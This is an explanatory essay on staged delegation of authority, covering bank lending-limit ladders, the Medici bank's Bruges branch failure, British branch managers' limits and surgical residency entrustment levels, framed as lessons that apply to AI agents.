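# Granting authority in stages: how banks and safety-critical institutions did it before AI, and what carries over to AI systems

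## What staged delegation is and how a ladder of limits works

Staged delegation means granting authority in steps, each larger than the last and each dependent on evidence from the one before. Banks use it for lending, hospitals for surgery, aviation regulators for new aircraft, and licensing offices for young drivers. A junior loan officer, for instance, approves small loans alone and sends larger ones to someone senior. If the small loans turn out well, the bank may let the officer approve larger ones. Developers and regulators now apply versions of this method to driverless cars and to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction.

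The party that grants authority is the principal. Whoever acts on its behalf is the agent, which may be a person, a firm or a machine. A full scheme of staged delegation has five parts:

- The unit of authority is whatever the principal measures out. Banks count money. Hospitals count patients or kinds of operation, aviation regulators count the minutes a twin-engined aircraft may fly from the nearest usable airport, and an operator of driverless cars may count streets or miles.
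- The authority limit is the largest amount, risk or scope an agent may decide on without asking someone else.
- A checkpoint is a point at which a human must review or approve before an action, or a larger grant of authority, goes ahead.
- The promotion rule is the stated evidence that allows a move to the next stage. Usually this is a track record, the observed results of the agent's past decisions. Where a machine has no record yet, the principal can build one by shadow running: the system produces decisions, and people record and compare them but do not carry them out.
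- Revocation is the reduction or withdrawal of authority already granted.

In bank lending, the limits and checkpoints are easy to find in print. Promotion rules are much harder to find.

### Competence and loyalty

A bank's head office cannot meet every borrower. According to *The effect of delegation of decision rights and control*, principals have formal authority, but real authority often lies with lower-level agents, because they collect the private information about local customers needed for a good decision. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The agent knows more than the principal and may have different goals, and the principal sees mostly results, often late. Suppose a loan officer whose bonus grows with the volume of lending approves a loan to a weak borrower. The loss may appear two years later, when nobody can easily tell whether it came from bad luck, bad judgement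 or bad faith.

The principal may doubt the agent's competence or loyalty. The officer may be unable to read a balance sheet, or may read it correctly and still lend to a cousin or for a bribe. These doubts call for different remedies. Practice on small cases and a track record do a fair amount to settle doubts about competence, since skill at judging small loans probably carries over, at least in part, to larger ones. They do less to settle doubts about loyalty, because a dishonest officer has good reason to behave well while the limit is low. Since 1985, economists have formally modelled how much a clean record can prove in such cases.

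To guard against disloyalty, banks rely more on separation of duties, which means splitting a task so that nobody can both propose and approve the same action, or both carry it out and record it. They also use a second check, a rule that another person must approve an action, which banks call the four-eyes principle. An authority limit helps with either doubt because it caps the loss from one bad decision, whatever the cause.

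### Canara Bank's ladder

Canara Bank, an Indian public-sector bank with its head office in Bengaluru, publishes its limits. Canara Bank's *Maximum Credit sanctioning powers to various authorities*, an undated table, lists the largest loan that each officer or committee may approve ("sanction", in Indian banking usage). Amounts are in lakh; one lakh is 100,000 rupees. In shortened form the ladder looks like this:

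| Who decides | Largest loan (lakh rupees) |
|---|---|
| Head of a small branch | 25 |
| Head of a medium branch | 50 |
| Head of a large branch | 75 |
| Chief manager | 300 |
| Assistant general manager | 500 |
| Committees at a regional office | 500 to 2,500 |
| Committees at a circle office, the tier above | 500 to 7,500 |
| General managers' committee at head office | 10,000 |
| Executive director's committee | 20,000 |
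| Credit approval committee of the board | 80,000 |
| Management committee of the board | above 80,000 |

Suppose a shopkeeper asks a small bank branch for a loan of 20 lakh (2 million) rupees. The branch head can approve it alone because the head's limit is 25 lakh.

A manufacturer asks the same branch for 400 lakh. The branch makes a recommendation, but the amount is far above the branch head's limit and also above a chief manager's limit of 300 lakh. Either an assistant general manager or the most junior committee at the regional office can approve the request, since each has a limit of 500 lakh.

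A request for 30,000 lakh, or 3 billion rupees, exceeds the limit of every officer and every committee of managers. The executive director's committee can approve up to 20,000 lakh, so the case goes to the board's credit approval committee.

The most anyone on this ladder can approve alone is 500 lakh, which is the limit for an assistant general manager. A committee headed by someone of the same rank can approve up to 1,000 lakh at a regional office and 1,500 lakh at a circle office. In effect, the bank requires a second check only on larger amounts, because on smaller ones a mistake costs less and a committee's time would cost more than it saved.

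All these figures are ceilings. Canara Bank notes that the power to approve varies with the borrower's risk rating, the security available and the type of credit. A branch head who may lend 20 lakh to a well-rated shopkeeper with property to pledge might have to send the same request upward if the rating were poor or the loan unsecured. The table gives no figures for this adjustment, but the ladder at KGB, another Indian bank, shows how security can change the rule. In its *Maximum Credit sanctioning powers to various authorities*, the ceilings run from 10 lakh for the head of the lowest category of branch to 500 lakh for the chairman's committee. They do not apply to gold loans or loans against deposits, among other exceptions. In those two cases the bank already holds something it can use to recover the money, so the officer's judgement of the borrower matters less.

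A cap on each loan does not limit how many loans an official can approve. A branch head who approves a hundred loans of 20 lakh has committed 2,000 lakh, four times what an assistant general manager may approve in one decision. Canara Bank deals with this by reviewing small loans after approval, whereas large loans are checked before the money is paid out. According to the bank's *Disclosure under RTI Act 2005*, a statement under India's Right to Information Act, an official with the power to approve a loan has absolute discretion to grant or refuse it, but must report each approval to the next higher authority for control and review. Control officers and internal inspectors also monitor how staff use their powers.

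An officer could also stay under a limit by splitting a loan, for example by lending 20 lakh to each of three firms that one family owns. In *General credit risk management* (2026), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international committee of bank supervisors, tells banks to identify borrowers with common ownership, management or family ties and treat them as one where appropriate. The committee is concerned there with the bank's total exposure, but the same grouping would reveal the split loan.

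The Canara table has no promotion rule. It attaches limits to posts, so an officer gains a higher limit by moving to a higher post, and the evidence for that move is in the bank's personnel decisions. Skrastins and Vig (2019), in *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, describe how this worked at an unnamed state-owned Indian bank with roughly 2,000 branches. The bank evaluated managers every year on the amount and profitability of their lending and on softer qualities such as communication with customers. Good performers could move to larger branches or better postings, and poor performers could be sent to places with weak infrastructure and schools. Managers who changed branches stayed answerable for defaults on their old loans for up to three years on average, so moving did not by itself make their records look clean.

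Branches moved up or down a level by a fixed rule. If a branch's combined loans and deposits exceeded a set threshold for eight quarters in a row, the bank gave it a more senior head, who brought a higher limit. A branch that stayed below the threshold for as long moved down a level. The rule was written in advance and left little room for dispute, but it measured the volume of business rather than how well the loans performed. British branch managers, by contrast, gained and lost personal limits over their careers.

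### What supervisors expect

Bank supervisors mostly let banks set their own limits and regulate how the ladder is structured. SAMA's *Delegation of Authority* (2013), a Saudi central bank rule, requires banks to document every delegation of authority to approve credit, under a structure that the board or one of its committees has approved. Each person's authority must fit their "level, experience, ability and character", which covers both competence and loyalty. SAMA suggests that banks tie authority to the borrower's risk rating, much as Canara Bank does. Banks must also specify how loans above a person's limit are escalated, periodically review the authority they have assigned, and run a system that detects misuse and reports it to senior management or the board. Staff who look after customers must not approve those customers' credit.

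That separation is the main concern of BC Financial Services Authority (BCFSA), which supervises credit unions in British Columbia. It had observed weak controls, including unclear accountability and lending staff who both brought in loans and approved them. Staff who do both are under pressure to approve loans when their performance depends on growth targets. Under BCFSA's *Delegated Lending Authority* (2023), best practice is for people with approval powers to report to an independent credit risk function and to have performance measures that reflect risk. A credit union that must give authority to its lending staff needs safeguards, such as having someone independent review the loans afterwards, or limiting the authority to low-risk borrowers, to amounts under a threshold, or to small increases for existing members. BCFSA also accepts that an automated decision on a retail loan may count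 as independent approval.

An earlier version of the guideline, BCFSA's *Delegated Lending Authority* (2022), was firmer about revocation. It called for management to use regular quality reports to "increase, decrease, revoke, or maintain" each person's authority at least once a year. It also said that appraisals of sales staff with approval powers should be separate from sales targets. Both passages were gone six months later. The newer version calls for regular reviews to find breaches of limits and to check that people have the knowledge their lending requires. Even the earlier version specified only when to reconsider someone's limit, without stating what results would earn a higher one.

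The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision warns against rewarding staff who generate short-term profits while exceeding their limits. If a bank pays them bonuses anyway, the limits that apply in practice differ from the ones it has written down.

### Between a licence and permanent approval

In staged delegation, an agent's authority keeps changing as new evidence about the agent comes in. Under a one-off licence, the agent passes a test once and then has full authority. The traditional driving licence worked this way. On the day after the test, a new driver could carry four friends along a motorway at night. The licensing office gathered its evidence before the driver had ever driven alone, and later evidence mattered only if it was bad enough to lead to the loss of the licence.

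Staged delegation also differs from permanent approval, where the agent only proposes and someone else always decides. Both extremes exist in banking. In *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) studied 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks that shared one rating model. The model calculated a rating from 1 to 8, and the loan officer could override it by filing a report with reasons. At all six banks, the officer's rank and the size of the bank's exposure determined whether a separate credit officer had to approve the result. But three banks had set their guidelines so that more than 90 per cent of ratings needed approval, and two had set them so that almost none did.

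Requiring approval permanently can distort the proposals being reviewed. Brown and colleagues found that loan officers proposed higher ratings when they knew someone would review them. The credit officers expected this and marked the ratings down, partly undoing the inflation. More experienced loan officers inflated the parts of a rating that a reviewer could least easily observe. Overall, the second check did not make the ratings more informative. The study concerns small firms, where much of what matters is hard to verify from a file, and it does not test whether the check stopped fraud. But it points to a difficulty for any promotion rule. These officers behaved differently under review, so a record of their reviewed proposals would have been a poor guide to how they would decide alone.

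### What the ladder costs

The most obvious drawback is delay. At the Indian bank that Skrastins and Vig studied, a decision within the branch took about 10 days on average, and one that had to go to a higher office took two months. The files went by post between 1999 and 2006, so the size of that gap partly reflects the period. Email delivers files faster, but they still have to wait until a busy approver can review them.

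Local knowledge can also be lost as it passes up a hierarchy. Skrastins and Vig could measure this loss because the bank's fixed rule for upgrading branches added a layer of management to some branches but not to others nearby. They looked only at loans under 500,000 rupees, which a junior manager could approve both before and after the change. For these loans, the only difference was that a more senior person in the branch could now overrule the junior manager. New lending fell by 9.9 per cent relative to comparable branches. The loans that the upgraded branches did make performed worse, with delinquencies 30 per cent higher and returns 15 per cent lower. Loan sizes also became more uniform, as one would expect if managers knew less about how borrowers differed.

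Branches made more of the larger loans that they could now decide internally instead of sending to a regional office, but this gain did not make up for the loss on small loans. Skrastins and Vig interpret both results as showing that more information is lost when decisions are made further from the people who gather it. Their data cannot show whether junior managers stopped gathering information because someone might overrule them, or gathered it but failed to pass it on.

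The damage was much smaller in Indian states where more people reported paying bribes for banking services. So the harm from an extra layer seems to depend on whether the bank has reason to doubt its officers' honesty. The layer mostly wastes the knowledge of honest officers who know their customers, but where officers may be taking bribes for loans, it also restrains them, which offsets some of the harm.

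Approvers can also renew a limit without reviewing it. In *What do banks (not) do?*, Banerjee and Duflo (2004) examined lending to firms at an Indian public-sector bank whose officers were supposed to reassess each firm's credit needs every year. In 64 per cent of cases the firm got exactly the same amount as the year before, although sales had risen in 73 per cent of cases. Some files held no assessment, as if nobody had opened them. Firms that were losing money also kept the same credit, when the bank should probably have cut it.

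Banerjee and Duflo blame officers' incentives for this, not the number of layers. Promotions depended only mildly on performance, while anti-corruption law presumed officials guilty if their decisions enriched a third party. Officers could safely repeat a predecessor's figure, but investigators could question a decision to change it. With Shawn Cole, they found that a bank's lending fell by 3 to 5 per cent relative to other banks in the month after a corruption investigation there. They propose changing the rules on who gets investigated so that a long record of honesty gives an officer some protection when a loan goes wrong.

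## Merchant partners and branch managers, 1397 to the 1980s

At the Indian bank that Skrastins and Vig studied, a loan officer could send a file to a higher office and wait two months for an answer. Fifteenth-century merchants seldom had that option. The Medici family of Florence ran the largest bank in Europe at the time, and prices in Bruges or London would change before its managers there could get a reply. So the family delegated a great deal, and it chose the people it relied on by promoting them in stages.

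Giovanni di Bicci de' Medici founded the Medici bank in 1397, and it closed in 1494. In 1452 it had branches in eight cities outside Florence. The branches and head office communicated almost entirely by letter, though managers travelled to Florence every two or three years to report in person.

### From factor to partner

An employee at a foreign branch usually started as a factor, a salaried assistant to the branch's director. According to *A Modern Look At The Banco De' Medici* (Fazzini, Fici and colleagues, 2016), a notary usually drew up the factor's contract, which listed his duties and limited his powers. A factor who did well could become director of a branch, and the Medici usually made their directors minority partners. A partner received living expenses and a share of the profits instead of a salary.

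Promotion could be quick. One man who was a clerk in 1401 was a junior partner by 1408. Francesco Sassetti rose from factor to manager in Avignon, and by 1458 he was in Florence helping Cosimo de' Medici, the founder's son, run the whole bank.

Each branch was a separate partnership with its own capital and books, and the Medici nearly always held most of the capital. In 1451 they had put in 72 per cent of the Bruges branch's capital of 3,000 pounds groat, a Flemish unit then worth five florins. Two partners had supplied the rest, including Angelo Tani with 10 per cent. The managing partner's share of the profit was larger than his share of the capital. In 1455 Alessandro Martelli, who managed the Venice branch, put up a seventh of its capital (2,000 of 14,000 ducats) and took a fifth of the profit. He had his own money to lose, and the extra share gave him more reason to seek profits.

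The bank also kept a list of who could commit it to a payment. *The Medici Bank Financial and Commercial Operations* (De Roover, 1946) describes a register of 1455 that named the manager and assistant managers in Florence who could write bills of exchange, which were written orders from one branch to another to pay. The branch in Rome was to pay a bill only if it was in the handwriting of one of three named men. De Roover also cites an earlier letter, from 1400, about bills that a firm in Genoa had declined because the handwriting was not that of the person who usually made them out.

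A partner's contract could be very detailed. When Tani took charge of the Bruges branch in the mid-1450s, he agreed to spend no more than 500 pounds groat a year on wool and cloth, and to give credit only to certain merchants. He could not sell foreign exchange on credit to any lord, and the branch had been barred from lending to princes since its foundation. He could not write insurance or trade on his own account. He could leave Bruges only for two nearby fairs and necessary business trips. He could not accept a gift worth more than one pound, entertain women, or spend more than 20 pounds a year on living expenses.

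Most of these rules guard against disloyalty, and only a few concern skill in banking. A manager who lives beyond his means or takes presents from customers has a motive to cheat. The rules also had a practical advantage, because other Florentines in Bruges did not need to see Tani's accounts to notice if he was living extravagantly.

The bank sent a factor to Venice to look for business, and he did so well that it opened a branch there in 1402 with him in charge. He then broke his partnership agreement by lending to Germans, and the branch suffered. He ended up a pauper, and Giovanni sent him 20 florins out of charity. His work as a scout had shown that he could find business, but he had not held enough of the bank's money for anyone to learn whether he would keep to a limit.

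### What Florence could see

The main check on a director came once a year, when he had to close his books and send Florence copies of his balance sheet and profit and loss account. The Medici could renew a partnership at the end of its term if they were satisfied, or end it sooner with six months' notice. They owned the trade name and the books, so a manager they dismissed could not carry on as a Medici banker.

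This system of review and revocation was good on paper, but the branch manager decided what value each loan had in the balance sheet, and he had usually made the loan himself. In Lyon, the manager Lionetto de' Rossi made his profits look larger than they were by assuming that far too few of his loans would go bad and by borrowing from other banks. Sassetti, by then general manager, discovered the fraud too late to keep the branch sound.

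To catch something like this, someone had to travel to the branch, read the books and ask the debtors whether they could pay. The Medici had the right to do this as majority partners. But according to Fazzini and colleagues, they cared little about frequent inspections, and this helped to bankrupt some of the branches, with Bruges the worst case.

### Tommaso Portinari in Bruges

Tommaso Portinari grew up in Cosimo's household and worked at the Bruges branch for more than 25 years without rising above assistant manager. Cosimo apparently did not trust him and held him back. After Cosimo died in 1464, Portinari, who was about 40, became manager and a partner with help from his brothers, who ran the Milan branch.

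Cosimo's son Piero tried to restrain Portinari, telling him to get rid of two galleys that the branch had bought and to make no loans to rulers. Piero died in December 1469, and his son Lorenzo the Magnificent took over at 20. Portinari then obtained partnership articles so favourable that he could live in Florence and visit the Low Countries only on business. In 1471, under Sassetti's influence, the bank dropped its long-standing ban on lending to rulers.

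Charles the Bold, duke of Burgundy, was the ruler who mattered in Bruges. His court bought large amounts of Florentine silk, and Portinari had become one of his councillors. Portinari's articles still capped his total lending at 6,000 pounds groat, already a generous limit at twice the whole branch's capital in 1451. Lorenzo later reckoned that Charles alone came to owe 16,150 pounds.

Other ventures also failed. The branch sold part of its interest in the galleys at a loss and lost the rest to shipwreck and pirates. Portinari had lent to the duke partly to secure the right to collect a toll at Gravelines, but the toll never earned much. The branch also took over the debts of the London branch, which had lent heavily to King Edward IV and to nobles on both sides of the Wars of the Roses. London's wool trade was profitable, but Portinari put it into a separate partnership instead of the Bruges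 branch. He owned 45 per cent of that partnership and 27.5 per cent of the branch, so his share of the wool profits was larger than his share of the Bruges losses.

Charles died in battle in 1477 with the loans unpaid. Portinari then lent more to Charles's successor, Maximilian of Austria, who repaid only a small part. In 1478 the Medici dissolved the partnership, and Lorenzo sent an agent to Bruges to go through the books. Portinari had insisted that the accounts were accurate, so in the settlement he had to accept the doubtful assets at the values he had given them.

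The Medici lost at least 70,000 florins, including the debts from London. In the early 1450s, the group's entire capital, including the partners' shares, had been about 88,000 florins. Lorenzo wrote bitterly of "the great profits which are accruing to us" under Portinari's management.

### Which part of the ladder failed

Promoting Portinari looks like the obvious mistake. Cosimo had watched him for a quarter of a century and still would not give him a branch, and nothing in the surviving story suggests that Portinari did anything in 1464 to change Cosimo's mind. Portinari rose because Cosimo had died and his own brothers had influence. If Cosimo had reasons for refusing, his successors do not seem to have followed them, which is the risk of keeping a promotion rule only in one person's head.

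The bank's ban on lending to rulers and its cap on the total lent could have limited the damage from a poor choice of manager. The ban was easier to enforce, since a single loan to the duke would have broken it, but head office chose to drop it. Although the cap stayed in the articles, it could work only if somebody added up the loans and acted on the result. Portinari both made the loans and valued them, and nobody from Florence checked in time. Combining such duties also helped ruin Barings Bank in 1995.

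Portinari's superiors were warned too. Tani, his predecessor in Bruges, asked Lorenzo to overrule Sassetti and restrict lending in London. Lorenzo answered that he did not understand such matters, and later said this was also why he had approved Portinari's schemes. So the principal had approved part of what happened in Bruges. The bank had a checkpoint, but Lorenzo could not judge what he was approving.

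On this reading, supervision failed more badly than the staged granting of authority. Fazzini and colleagues lean toward this view in comparing two heads of the bank. Cosimo gave his directors wide powers but kept strategic control, whereas Lorenzo took little interest in the bank and left too much to directors who sometimes took advantage of this.

The figure of 16,150 pounds may be unreliable because it comes from a memorandum by Lorenzo, who wanted to blame Portinari and was in dispute with him over money. Other accounts put the duke's debt at 9,500 pounds in 1478, which would still be well over the cap. *Relations with Florence and The Activities of Tommaso Portinari*, a chapter in a 2005 book on Charles the Bold, treats both the extent and the wisdom of the loans as controversial, and stresses that Portinari served two masters, the Medici and the duke. *In defence of a medieval banker*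 (Boone, 2021) takes Portinari's side.

A banker at a princely court also had less freedom than his contract implied. In London, the king could stop the Medici from exporting English wool, which Florence's cloth industry needed, and he wanted loans in exchange for allowing the exports. The manager there probably could not stay in business without exceeding his lending limit. When a customer has that much power over a branch, head office has to decide whether to have the branch at all, because the manager cannot solve the problem by being prudent.

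### Trading companies

The chartered trading companies had the same difficulty over much greater distances. The East India Company, chartered by the English crown in 1600, traded with Asia by sailing ship. A letter to India took roughly half a year, and the reply took about as long. The Hudson's Bay Company, chartered in 1670, bought furs at posts on Hudson Bay in northern Canada. Its ships could reach the bay only in summer, so London and the posts exchanged letters about once a year.

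No director in London could approve a purchase of cotton or beaver pelts under these conditions. The companies had to rely on measures taken before or after a decision. They issued general instructions and took bonds, sums that an employee or his guarantors would forfeit if he misbehaved. They read his letters and accounts when the ships came home, and could recall or dismiss him if they disliked what they found. These measures could deter bad transactions but could not block them as they happened.

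The main temptation was private trade, in which an employee used his position to deal on his own account. The East India Company paid low salaries and for long periods let its employees trade for themselves within Asia, while it tried to keep the trade between Asia and Europe. Permission to trade was in effect part of their pay. This saved the company money, but it gave employees businesses that competed with the company's for their attention and for the best goods, much as Portinari's wool partnership did. The Hudson's Bay Company forbade private dealing in furs. Its ban was easier to enforce because its employees lived together in a few small posts and could send goods home only on the company's ships.

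### Limits in British branch banking

In 1900 a British branch manager was a day's post from head office, so his bank could check individual loans before he made them. Earlier, banks had little need to do this. In 1874 English and Welsh joint-stock banks, which were owned by shareholders, had between ten and eleven branches on average, and their directors were often local businessmen who already knew the borrowers. Mergers then reduced the number of these banks from 128 in 1880 to 65 in 1905. By 1918 five large banks dominated the country, and a director in London could not know every corn merchant in Brighton or farmer in Wiltshire who wanted a loan.

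In *Trust and virtue in banking*, Newton (2000) used the banks' archives from about 1870 to 1920 to study how they coped. After the City of Glasgow Bank failed in 1878, lenders elsewhere tightened their procedures. At the Midland Bank, directors began to examine quarterly lists of overdrawn accounts and visited branches more often. The banks also limited how much branch managers could lend on their own authority. From about 1900, a Midland manager could lend up to 2,000 pounds without board approval. At the City Bank, the limit was between 500 and 1,000 pounds per customer, depending on the branch. Managers at the London Joint Stock Bank could approve a few hundred pounds. A country manager at the London, County and Westminster could lend up to 250 pounds before 1909 and 500 afterwards.

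So a Midland manager could decide alone on a loan eight times as large as one that a manager at the London, County and Westminster had to send to London. The banks lent in the same country under the same law. The gap suggests that they had no shared idea of how much a branch manager could safely decide, and Newton's account doesn't indicate that any of them set its limit by studying losses.

Contemporaries disagreed about how the limits affected borrowers. The economist Frederick Lavington complained in 1921 that a mechanically trained manager who knew less about the district had replaced the influential local banker. Edward Holden, the chairman of the Midland, had told a government committee in 1918 that the new system favoured small businesses. The best evidence in Newton's article is Judith Wale's comparison of overdrafts at the Leicestershire Banking Company before and after the Midland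 took it over in 1900. The Midland lent to as many customers without security as the Leicestershire had. Some industries received fewer overdrafts, but increases elsewhere more than made up for this.

That is a milder outcome than Skrastins and Vig found in India, where new lending fell after a bank added a layer of management. So little local knowledge was lost perhaps because the Leicestershire directors stayed on as an advisory committee and their former chairman joined the Midland's board. But this is only one takeover, and other banks gave their managers much less discretion.

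### Opinion books

Head office could review a manager's judgement only if he wrote it down. Managers kept "opinion" and "character" books, ledgers of what they and others knew about each customer. At one branch of the National Provincial Bank, the instructions for 1912 to 1923 were to record the customer's stock, debts, investments and property, as well as business habits and "character and connections (if of value)".

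The entries call customers "respectable", "steady", "safe" or "thrifty". Newton shows that managers mostly used these words to mean that a customer was reliable in business with the bank, though they sound like moral verdicts. The manager of the Midland's Whitechapel branch described two brothers who dealt in rags as trustworthy and respectable, and recorded in the same book that both had just served six months' hard labour for handling stolen goods. He cared that they had banked at the branch since 1898 and met their payments promptly.

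Managers also trusted customers up to a particular amount, just as their own employers trusted them. They often called a customer safe "for that amount" or responsible "for the figures". A firm that had repaid 500 pounds on time had shown that it could handle that much. Long-standing customers got more latitude. The Brighton branch of the National Provincial had corn merchants who sometimes exceeded their agreed limit without notice, and the manager still considered them good.

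A written record did not make judgements consistent. In 1901 the manager of a branch in Tunstall, in the Potteries, thought one customer "very industrious and steady". Four years later his successor, with the first manager's notes in front of him, called the man's loan unjustified and demanded the 100 pounds back. Either the man's business had declined or the managers had different standards, and the book does not show which.

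Newton acknowledges that the banks she studied all survived long enough to become part of the big five, but she thinks the bias is small because few English banks failed after 1878. A more serious problem is that the books rarely record how a manager or head office used the information in a decision. She could not establish how far centralisation changed who received a loan.

### From junior clerk to manager

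The evidence on how people came to hold these limits is clearer for a later period. *The computer says no*, an article on the decline of the traditional branch manager, draws on interviews with 32 retired British bankers. Most had joined at 16 or 17, between the mid-1950s and the early 1970s. One recalled that his first task was sticking stamps on envelopes.

A recruit typically moved from junior clerk to cashier, then to work on securities (the property and guarantees that customers pledged for loans), and then to senior clerk. Anyone who wanted to go further had to pass the Institute of Bankers' examinations, and could then become an assistant manager or manager of a branch. In practice, only men could follow this path for most of the period.

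Between branch posts, the bank often sent people to a regional office to work in lending control, which supervised branch loans, or put them on an inspection team. This was probably one of the better features of the system. Someone who had spent two years reading other managers' bad loans had seen many more failures than he could have had in his own branch, at no extra cost to the bank. He had also learned what inspectors look for, which would help him run a branch properly but might also help him hide misconduct.

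The banks decided each move according to their own needs and their view of the employee. None of the retired managers described a written promotion rule. They said that skill grew slowly under an older manager, and they believed nobody could acquire it on a short graduate programme. They saw the size of a personal lending limit as a measure of the bank's trust, and a successful lender could expect promotion. A manager whose branch was profitable and well run had a good deal of freedom. One who took over a Barclays branch in a market town in the early 1980s remembered being told little more than to develop the business and being wished good luck.

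The banks regulated conduct as well as lending. The National Provincial's rule book of 1914 forbade staff to drink to excess, gamble or speculate in securities, and Tani's contract had contained similar rules. The banks also expected managers to join the Rotary club or the chamber of trade. Managers did so mainly to find customers and hear local news, but membership also made them well known in the town, which gave them more to lose from a scandal.

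### The cancelled signature

A manager's signature committed the bank, as the handwriting of three men in Florence had in 1455. Taking away the authority to sign was the most severe penalty short of dismissal. A former Midland manager recalled a daily circular of new appointments, which sometimes reported that a colleague had moved to "duties where his signature is no longer required". Everyone understood this to mean that the man was a clerk again, in a back office, and that his career was badly damaged.

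Revoking authority by circular was quick and left no doubt about who could still approve a loan. Every branch read the circular, so it also warned other managers, which a private reprimand could not do. But the wording was the same whether a manager had lent foolishly or stolen, although a poor judge of loans might have recovered with a lower limit and some supervision. Such a harsh penalty may also have encouraged managers to hide a bad loan in the hope that it would be repaid, though the interviews offer no direct evidence of that.

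The interviews have to be read with care. Eighteen of the 32 people had worked for Midland or its successor HSBC, ten for Barclays and none for NatWest, another of the four big banks. Most volunteered after seeing a notice in a magazine for the bank's pensioners, and another five came through friends or acquaintances. Twenty-five had managed branches. The interviewees were describing events from decades earlier, and many regretted the decline of their profession. People who had lost their signatures were perhaps less likely to come forward. The article presents the accounts as a picture of how managers saw their work and does not claim that they represent all British banks. It has no loan data, so it cannot show whether the managers lent well.

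The managers disagreed on that point. Some thought experience beat any formula in business lending, while others accepted that credit scoring predicted repayment of personal loans better than they had. They agreed that the job had changed. One Midland manager said that between 1980 and 1983 his bank moved business lending from many branches to area offices, leaving the branch manager with small personal loans and the running of the building. Over the following years, managers lost much of their remaining discretion to credit scoring. Sales targets multiplied, and by the 1990s they affected pay. One manager remembered his area director ringing almost every day to ask what he was selling, and several said the pressure for new business led to loans they would once have refused.

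A few personal lending limits survived well after that. In the early to mid-2000s, one HSBC manager could lend up to 100,000 pounds without asking anyone. He said the highest limit for a manager at any rival bank in his East Midlands town was 30,000 pounds, and only for loans that were credit scored.

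## Surgeons and new drivers earn independence, 1889 to 2026

The retired British bank managers had learned to lend under an older manager, and nobody gave them a written rule for earning a higher limit. Surgeons trained in much the same way for most of the twentieth century, but since 2005 medical educators have tried to specify what trainees must be able to do before a senior surgeon lets them operate unsupervised. Staged driving licences use much simpler rules, but they cover so many teenagers that researchers can estimate their effect on deaths.

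### From years served to judged readiness

American surgical residency began in 1889 at Johns Hopkins University Hospital in Baltimore, under William Stewart Halsted. According to *Evaluation of Graduates of Residency in Digestive Surgery and Coloproctology*, he required medical graduates to be available full-time, and they spent so long in the hospital that people called them residents. Halsted gradually increased their responsibilities until they could work on their own. Other departments at the hospital adopted the system, and from 1933 American doctors needed a residency certificate to practise a specialty.

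Years of service measure skill only roughly. Of two residents who finish the same five-year programme, one may have removed 200 gallbladders and the other 40. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch specialist in medical education, proposed dividing a doctor's job into "entrustable professional activities", pieces of work that a supervisor can hand over once the trainee is ready, such as treating a patient with gallbladder disease. *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* distinguishes these activities, which describe the work, from competencies, which describe a person's qualities. A supervisor therefore has to decide whether to let a resident do a particular operation alone, a more practical question than whether she is a good surgeon.

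### The levels of supervision in one operation

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits American residency programmes. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026) defines three categories of supervision:

- Under direct supervision, the supervising doctor is with the resident for the key parts of the work or, where the specialty allows it, follows by a live link.
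- Under indirect supervision, the doctor is not watching but is immediately available to advise or step in.
- Under oversight, the doctor reviews the work afterwards, as Canara Bank does with small loans.

First-year residents must start under direct supervision.

Ten Cate's scale has five levels. The American Board of Surgery (2023), which certifies surgeons in the United States, has described how residents at different levels perform keyhole removal of a gallbladder. The main danger is cutting the wrong duct, so the surgeon first clears away tissue until only two structures, a duct and an artery, visibly enter the gallbladder. Surgeons call this the critical view of safety. The board's scale stops at the fourth level, "practice ready". An earlier version, piloted in 28 programmes, had a fifth (American Board of Surgery, *ABS GS EPA Speakers Bureau Grand Rounds*, 2024).

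| Level | Supervision on the five-level scale | What the board expects to see in a gallbladder operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trainee watches | Identifies normal anatomy but has difficulty coordinating both hands |
| 2 | Trainee operates with a supervisor present and guiding | Can explain the critical view of safety but cannot reliably obtain it |
| 3 | Trainee operates with a supervisor quickly available | Obtains the critical view in routine cases and handles instruments smoothly |
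| 4 | Supervisor is at a distance or reviews afterwards | Can operate on essentially all patients and recognises when to change the plan |
| 5 | Trainee supervises junior colleagues | Can teach others (pilot version only) |

The match is approximate. The board calls its lowest level "limited participation", which allows a resident to do more than watch.

The board also limits the cases that each activity covers. The American Board of Surgery's *General Surgery Entrustable Professional Activities Clinical Competency Committee Guide* (2025) includes recurrent hernias in the activity for abdominal wall hernias, but excludes complex reconstruction. The thyroid disease activity covers removal of the whole gland but not repeat neck operations. A resident trusted with ordinary cases is therefore not automatically trusted with rare, difficult ones. Airlines similarly restrict new captains in poor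 weather.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

The evidence consists of many short ratings. After treating a patient with the resident, the supervising surgeon records how much supervision the resident would need if the same problem came up again. Each rating is a prediction based on what the surgeon has just seen.

General surgery programmes across the country began collecting these ratings in July 2023, and the board will require them from people applying for certification in 2028. *Experience With EPAs During the Year of Progressive Engagement* (2025) counted 134,894 ratings from 349 programmes in the first year. The number per institution ranged from 1 to 1,525. Residents themselves filled in slightly more than half of the ratings in the board's own app.

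A committee in each programme reviews every resident's evaluations at least twice a year and advises the programme director, who makes the final decision on promotion. But the supervising surgeon decides how much of each operation to hand over, given the resident's skill and the patient's condition. A resident who usually works under indirect supervision may be supervised directly when a patient is sicker. ACGME requires residents to know the limits of their authority, and programmes to list the events in which a resident must contact a supervisor. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) Tracked Changes Copy* (2026), a proposed revision of September 2026, would also require each programme to write down how it judges that a resident is ready for more independence.

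This promotion rule is much more explicit than any the banks had, but it still depends on personal judgement, which is least consistent in the middle of the scale. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance* compared the trust that supervisors placed in medical students with their ratings of the students' skill. The lowest and highest levels of trust mostly matched the skill ratings, but the three levels between them matched poorly. Among students whose written notes still needed a full double check, 55.5 per cent were rated around "competent" and 41.4 per cent around "advanced". Hospital workloads may add to the inconsistency. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* observes that supervisors often make these daily decisions implicitly, guided by the hospital's need to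 get work done.

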